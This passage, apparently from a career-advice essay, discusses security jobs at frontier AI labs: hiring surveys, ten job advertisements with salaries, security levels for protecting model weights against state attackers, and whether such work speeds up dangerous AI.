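So far, security professionals mostly report the second effect. In May, ISC2 (2026) surveyed 856 who used AI at work, and 56% said it had reduced the need for entry-level staff over the past year, while 12% said it had increased that need. About two-thirds were spending more time deciding when to trust AI's recommendations, and nearly as many were spending more time checking its output. Asked whether AI had reduced the need for foundational security skills, 62% disagreed and 26% agreed. That result is not surprising, since the respondents' careers depend on those skills.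 The extra checking is harder to dismiss, because respondents were describing how they spend their time, and roughly nine in ten said that AI recommendations had led to incorrect outcomes where they worked.

Job advertisements give less consistent evidence. SC Media's *AI skills in cybersecurity jobs double, but junior hiring lags* (2026) summarises an AI Workforce Consortium report on the G7 countries, which found that senior-titled security roles had grown by 65% and junior ones by 5.9%. But *Cybersecurity Jobs Report, 2026 through September* (2026), by the staffing firm CyberSN, counted 235,786 American security postings in the first nine months of the year, 26% fewer than in the same months of 2025. *US Cybersecurity Job Postings Fall 26%, Hitting Four Year Low* (Coker, 2026) reports that the fall was especially large for leadership jobs such as chief information security officer. The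 two counts cover different sets of countries, and a senior engineer isn't a security chief, so both could be right. Neither is strong evidence about frontier labs, which make up a tiny part of the market.

If employers do stop hiring beginners, they will eventually run short of experienced staff. James Lyne, chief executive of the SANS Institute, has given a similar warning, and although his organisation sells security training, the logic is sound. The institute found that among organisations whose security roles had changed because of AI, 32% reported cuts to the analysts who watch for and investigate alerts, a job in which many people learn the trade. Only 16% of organisations had reduced their total headcount. A lab therefore can't count on the wider industry to keep producing experienced recruits.

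AI's most visible effect on security work has been in finding software flaws. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic said that Mythos had found vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. Respondents to ISC2's 2026 survey wanted faster, almost continuous patching to keep up with the number of flaws AI was finding.

Patching is often a job for systems engineers. DasSarma once spent several months trying to upgrade the operating system on large machines at an American biotechnology information centre. The new version broke the component that looked up users, and she left for another job without solving the problem. That wasn't a security update, but those can break things in the same way, which is one reason organisations put them off. If AI keeps finding flaws faster than people can repair them, engineers who can change a big system without breaking it may gain as much value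 as security veterans, at least until agents can do that work reliably.

Researchers seem to have tested whether AI can make a newcomer the equal of an expert more directly in biology than in security. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments worked on computer-based problems for up to 13 hours. Those with access to AI models did better on nearly every task than those with only the internet, and they beat the experts' scores on several benchmarks. But the models often did better still without a human. The novices added nothing on those tasks, so the results are weak support for hiring novices.

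By contrast, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial of laboratory work in which AI did not make novices more likely to complete the main sequence of tasks. Few novices completed it with or without AI, so the trial could easily have missed an effect. AI did help with growing cells. The models used were also much less capable than those available at the end of 2026.

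Security involves both kinds of work. Looking for a flaw in a program resembles the computer-based problems, while persuading a colleague to report a suspicious friend or deciding whether to shut down a training run is more like the laboratory. A retrained generalist with good AI tools could catch up quickly on the first kind of work and slowly on the second. A security veteran can use the same tools to learn machine learning, and may benefit more from them because most of what the veteran has to learn is conceptual.

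## What awaits an experienced security professional who moves to an AI lab?

Frontier labs pay experienced security staff very well and rarely require much knowledge of AI, judging by ten job advertisements (five from Anthropic, three from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind). Anthropic last updated its five on 21 August 2026, and Google posted its two in July and August. OpenAI's are undated. The labs may have filled some of these jobs, and ten advertisements can't represent all their security hiring.

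### What do the labs ask for?

Three of the jobs involve protecting model weights directly. Anthropic's *Staff+ Software Security Engineer* (2026) would design systems to protect weights, training data and customer data. OpenAI's *Security Engineer, Infrastructure Security* would join the team that secures the company's computing clusters, including the ways people and programs can access the weights. OpenAI's *Principal Security Engineer, Infrastructure Security* is a more senior post on the same team.

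The other seven jobs protect what surrounds the weights. OpenAI's *Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection & Response* would look for employees who abuse their access. Anthropic also wanted an *Offensive Hardware Security Engineer, Platform Security* (2026) to find flaws in its hardware and a *Staff+ Application Security Engineer* (2025) to secure its software and AI agents. It wanted a *Security Engineer, Corporate Security* (2026) to protect staff laptops and accounts, and a *Staff+ Security Engineer, Risk Engineering* (2026) to work out which risks to fix first. At Google, the *Senior Security Engineer, Agentic Red Team, DeepMind* (2026) would attack AI agents to find their weaknesses, and the *Senior Software Engineer, Product Security, DeepMind* (2026) would secure products such as the Gemini app.

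| Lab | Job | Experience | Knowledge of AI | Salary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Software security | At least 8 years in software engineering, with deep security expertise | None required | $405,000–485,000 |
| Anthropic | Hardware | 8 years or more preferred | Securing AI infrastructure preferred | $320,000–405,000 |
| Anthropic | Risk | At least 8 years in software or security engineering | Building tools with language models preferred | $320,000–405,000 |
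| Anthropic | Applications | 7 years or more preferred | Regular use of language models preferred | $320,000–485,000 |
| Anthropic | Corporate security | Senior, but no number of years | Building tools with language models preferred | $320,000–405,000 |
| OpenAI | Infrastructure | No number of years | None required | $266,000–445,000 |
| OpenAI | Infrastructure (principal) | No number of years | Skill in using AI models for security | $347,000–490,000 |
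| OpenAI | Insider threats | 5 years or more | None required | $266,000–385,000 |
| Google | Red team | 5 years | Required: how language models and agents work, and how to attack them | $174,000–253,000 |
| Google | Product security | 8 years of coding, 5 of application security | None required | $207,000–300,000 |

OpenAI and Google offer equity on top of these salaries, and Google adds a target bonus of 15 or 20%.

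Only the red-team job requires knowledge of how language models work, and that job consists of attacking them. This supports the claim by 80,000 Hours that security professionals can learn what they need about AI as they go. When the labs want AI skills, they mostly want people who can use models as tools. In Anthropic's application security team, Claude already analyses code, drafts fixes and sorts the flaws that outsiders report, while people handle what the company calls "the judgment layer". A security veteran who has never worked with AI agents would need some new skills, but could start learning them in their present job.

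Programming is a bigger obstacle. All five Anthropic jobs require it, and someone who has spent a career on audits and written policies would struggle to get most of the ten jobs. For its risk engineer, Anthropic preferred someone who knew standards such as SOC 2 well enough to see what compliance "does and does not buy you". DasSarma made much the same point with the joke about the fence post.

The labs don't clearly prefer people who have spent their whole careers in security. Anthropic wanted eight years of experience for its software security and risk jobs, but would count years of software engineering. An engineer who moved into security three or four years ago, and learned it thoroughly, might qualify. Anthropic also encourages people to apply even if they don't meet every requirement, so the table probably overstates what it takes to be hired.

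Joining a lab may also mean relocating. All ten jobs are available in the United States, and only the red-team job is also offered elsewhere, in Zürich. In 2022 DasSarma told 80,000 Hours that she wouldn't be surprised if Anthropic one day restricted remote work for security reasons. Three of Anthropic's five jobs are now on-site, while OpenAI allows remote work within the country for all three of its jobs.

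The ten jobs only partly match the shortages that 80,000 Hours considers most acute. Two OpenAI jobs focus on infrastructure security, an Anthropic job partly covers it, and one job covers hardware, but none is about verifying agreements on AI. A lab has less reason to pay for that than for protecting its own property, so the work is probably easier to find elsewhere. The skills do overlap, since Anthropic's hardware engineer would audit systems that prove cryptographically what software a machine is running, and an inspector verifying an agreement could use similar proofs.

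### Should a candidate retrain first?

80,000 Hours tells experienced people to start applying at once, because their skills are scarce and an employer may hire them sooner than they expect. The labs' job advertisements support this advice, since most of the requirements take years of engineering to meet and a short course on AI would do little to help. Candidates can keep their present job while they apply. Senior security hiring often takes six months or longer across the industry, and someone who retrained first would still face that wait afterwards.

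Some interview practice may still be sensible. *Team Pillars*, a guide for candidates to Anthropic's security teams hosted outside the company's website, describes a process that starts with a coding test for engineers, followed by a system design exercise, a discussion of a past project, interviews over two days and reference checks. Candidates for management start with a discussion of their leadership experience instead.

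For people who want to explore the field or make contacts, 80,000 Hours lists two fellowships aimed at professionals, Anthropic Fellows and Heron's Research Fellowship. The ERA Fellowship is for learning about a specific security problem. BlueDot Impact teaches a course on the strategic questions advanced AI raises, and there is also a week-long AI security bootcamp. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) funds career transitions, which could help someone who needs to leave a job before finding the next one.

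The main employers outside the labs are the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the UK's AI Security Institute, RAND, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, and Irregular. Smaller employers include Redwood Research, Palisade Research and the SL5 Task Force. 80,000 Hours says that non-profits and small companies can often match the pay of other security jobs, while governments pay less.

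It also warns that AI changes so quickly that a person's work may soon be out of date. Colleagues at small organisations often know little about security, so a newcomer may get little feedback and have to decide alone what to work on. That should suit someone senior better than someone still learning. The problem is likely to be smaller at a lab with a large security team.

### How did Anthropic build its security team?

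In his talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Jeffrey Ladish (2024) said that Anthropic's security team in 2022 was two people working part-time, himself and Ben Mann. He seems not to have counted DasSarma, who did security alongside other work. By the time of the talk, in February 2024, the team had grown to a few dozen under Jason Clinton, who had long experience at Google, and the company planned to double it soon. Ladish had left Anthropic in 2022, so he was describing the later team as an outsider.

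That growth fits the advice fairly well, since a small company started with the people it had, then brought in a veteran to lead a proper team. Clinton also helped train others and ran a reading group for security engineers around DEF CON, a large hacking conference.

No recent figure for the team's size seems to be public. If the planned doubling happened, the team would have had roughly 50 to 100 people, near the number RAND recommends for SL4. *Team Pillars* describes nine specialised groups, including two for hardware and operating systems and two for detecting and responding to attacks, but gives no headcount or leader's name. A newcomer today would probably take over part of an existing programme, though Anthropic still described its software security work as "largely greenfield", meaning there is little existing design to work around.

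### Can a good hire change much?

Ladish thought that securing model weights was among the most tractable problems in AI safety because it needs no new fundamental science. People already know how to write secure code and build secure hardware, and much of the job is to recruit them and apply what they know. The work also needs some new research. Phones became much harder to break into partly because manufacturers added a separate security chip, and Ladish hoped engineers could develop something similar for data centres.

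He was much less hopeful about whether companies would pay for it. They already want to protect valuable property, which he thought might get them to SL3 and in some cases SL4. He guessed that SL5 would cost about a third of an AI company's budget, but admitted that this was not a careful estimate. If he was right, a rival with the same budget that spent nothing on security would have 50% more to spend on everything else. A company that paid for SL5 alone would therefore risk falling behind rivals with weaker security.

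An individual engineer can't change that, and even a chief security officer can do little without the power to refuse compromises, which RAND wanted security teams to have at SL4. But good engineers can reduce the burden of security, much of which comes from slowing other people down. The labs seem to know this. OpenAI wanted its insider threat engineer to balance controls against the friction they cause, and Anthropic wants its corporate security engineer to find colleagues another way to work when a control hinders them. A lab might accept much stronger protection if its researchers barely noticed it.

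Ladish wanted the government to help with the rest. Governments have the best attackers, who could test a lab more realistically than any commercial red team because they can do things that would be illegal for a contractor, such as planting a spy on the staff. They also know how to screen people, while hiring laws limit what a company may ask. He didn't want to leave the job to governments alone, because he thought the best defenders worked at technology companies and because governments have often failed to protect their own secrets. For example, Chinese state hackers took 22 million records from a US government personnel database, including the private details that people disclose to get a security clearance. He also worried about a government having sole control of such a powerful technology. He argued for some kind of partnership but had no clear plan for one.

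One of his examples doesn't fit the argument about incentives well. China stole designs for the F-35 fighter by breaking into some of the less secure companies that worked on it. The US government had strong reasons to protect the aircraft and still failed. So better incentives may be necessary for SL5, but they wouldn't be enough without also securing all the suppliers.

80,000 Hours reports that in 2026 the US government, citing national security, forced Anthropic to disable Fable, a public version of Mythos, a few days after its release. This intervention gave Anthropic none of the testing, screening or protection that Ladish had in mind.

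### Do the labs have a credible plan against states?

AI Lab Watch, a newsletter critical of the AI companies, examined their published safety policies and concluded that the companies planned only for SL3 or SL4, even for very powerful models. OpenAI's policy listed sensible measures but didn't specify which attackers they should stop. Google DeepMind's went as high as SL4, but only as a recommendation. Anthropic's standard at the time did not cover many insiders or state programmes that specifically targeted the company. Anthropic said its next standard would protect against states, but it had not worked out the details.

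All three policies also allowed a lab to do less if a competitor went ahead without similar safeguards. The labs may have revised the policies since, but the reason for those exceptions remains. As AI Lab Watch points out, a company can't easily prove how secure it is, so each one has grounds to suspect the others of cutting corners. Better verification would help, which is a reason to care about that shortage even if few labs advertise verification jobs.

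Like the SL5 Task Force, the newsletter called for labs to prepare for SL5 before they needed it. From conversations with security people, the author had the impression that the preparation would take at least a couple of years. Some of the work may become much faster as AI improves, so the author suggested starting with the parts that AI won't speed up much.

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, accepts much of this in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* but is less pessimistic. He agrees that no company can afford to secure everything against states by itself. He would give up on protecting most algorithmic secrets and concentrate on the weights of the most important models. The weight files are huge and few people need direct access to them, so a data centre could let questions and answers through while limiting how much data leaves, and require several people to approve any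 transfer of the weights.

He also points out that security sometimes works. Nobody seems to have stolen a nuclear weapon and used it on a city, and the organisations that vouch for the identity of websites routinely keep their most valuable cryptographic keys safe. But when DasSarma discussed such keys with 80,000 Hours, she noted that they are very small as well as very valuable, and thought that other assets would be harder to protect in the same way. A lab can't leave its model in a vault for months, as an organisation can with a key, because it has to run the model all day. However, a model of several terabytes would take longer to steal than a key, which a thief can copy in an instant.

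Brundage proposes sharing the cost. Governments could fund research that no single company would pay for, and companies could publish secure designs for others to adapt. Some measures also make work easier, such as letting staff sign in to everything through one system. RAND concluded in August 2026 that companies can already build SL5 facilities for running finished models, which gives some support to his narrower goal. Training is harder to protect because researchers keep changing the software and need much more access.

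### Where does lab security stand in late 2026?

Nobody outside the labs can say with much confidence how secure they are. In February 2024 Ladish made an "informed guess" that most labs were between SL2 and SL3, and he expected that states had already stolen some model weights. Thiergart's guess was similar. The labs have hired many people since Ladish spoke, but attackers now have better AI.

By its own account, Anthropic, one of the leading labs, was not yet secure enough in November 2026 for the model it was about to train. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Amodei wrote that no security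 incident had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic wanted a higher standard than it had at the time (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

The delay is also some evidence against Ladish's view of incentives. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and Anthropic accepted the delay without any rival doing the same. But the passage leaves out which attackers the new standard should stop, and six weeks is very short compared with the years that others expect SL5 to take.

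A company that decides its security has to improve by January has little time to hire, so its current employees do most of the work. A professional who wants to help with such an effort has to join well before then, which is another reason to apply early.

### Does protecting a lab help it build more dangerous models?

Security work at an AI lab also speeds up AI development to some extent. OpenAI lists "enabling researchers" among its security team's principles, and Anthropic wanted its hardware engineer to add protections without slowing down training. In 2022 DasSarma was responsible both for securing Anthropic's machines and for getting as much useful computing as possible out of them. The connection is now even more direct, because if Anthropic won't train its next model until its security is good enough, improving security brings that model closer.

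In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin asked DasSarma whether labs should simply not train models that would be disastrous if they leaked, since nobody could reliably stop a determined state. She agreed that this was a reason not to train them. But she thought people would find such models very tempting and build them anyway, so it was important for her and her colleagues to develop ways to defend them. Even noticing an attack in progress could keep a model contained for longer.

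Her answer is about whether to train a model, and it justifies taking a job at a lab only if the lab would train the model without the new recruit. That is probably true for most engineers, since a company offering over $400,000 a year can usually find someone else. It is less clear for a rare specialist whose work would let a lab go ahead sooner. The answer also justifies too much, because a researcher who makes models more capable could equally say that someone else would do it.

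Security staff have a better case than that researcher, because theft spreads dangerous models to people who may take less care with them. Theft also makes caution harder. AI Lab Watch argues that if rivals can immediately steal an AI that greatly speeds up research, its developer can't give much priority to safety without falling behind. A lab with secure weights can pause for longer without falling behind. Its leaders decide whether to pause, so a security engineer who takes the job is partly betting that they will.

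Someone unwilling to make that bet could write standards at the SL5 Task Force or test defences at Irregular. The labs would benefit from that work too, but it could also help governments decide what to require of the labs.
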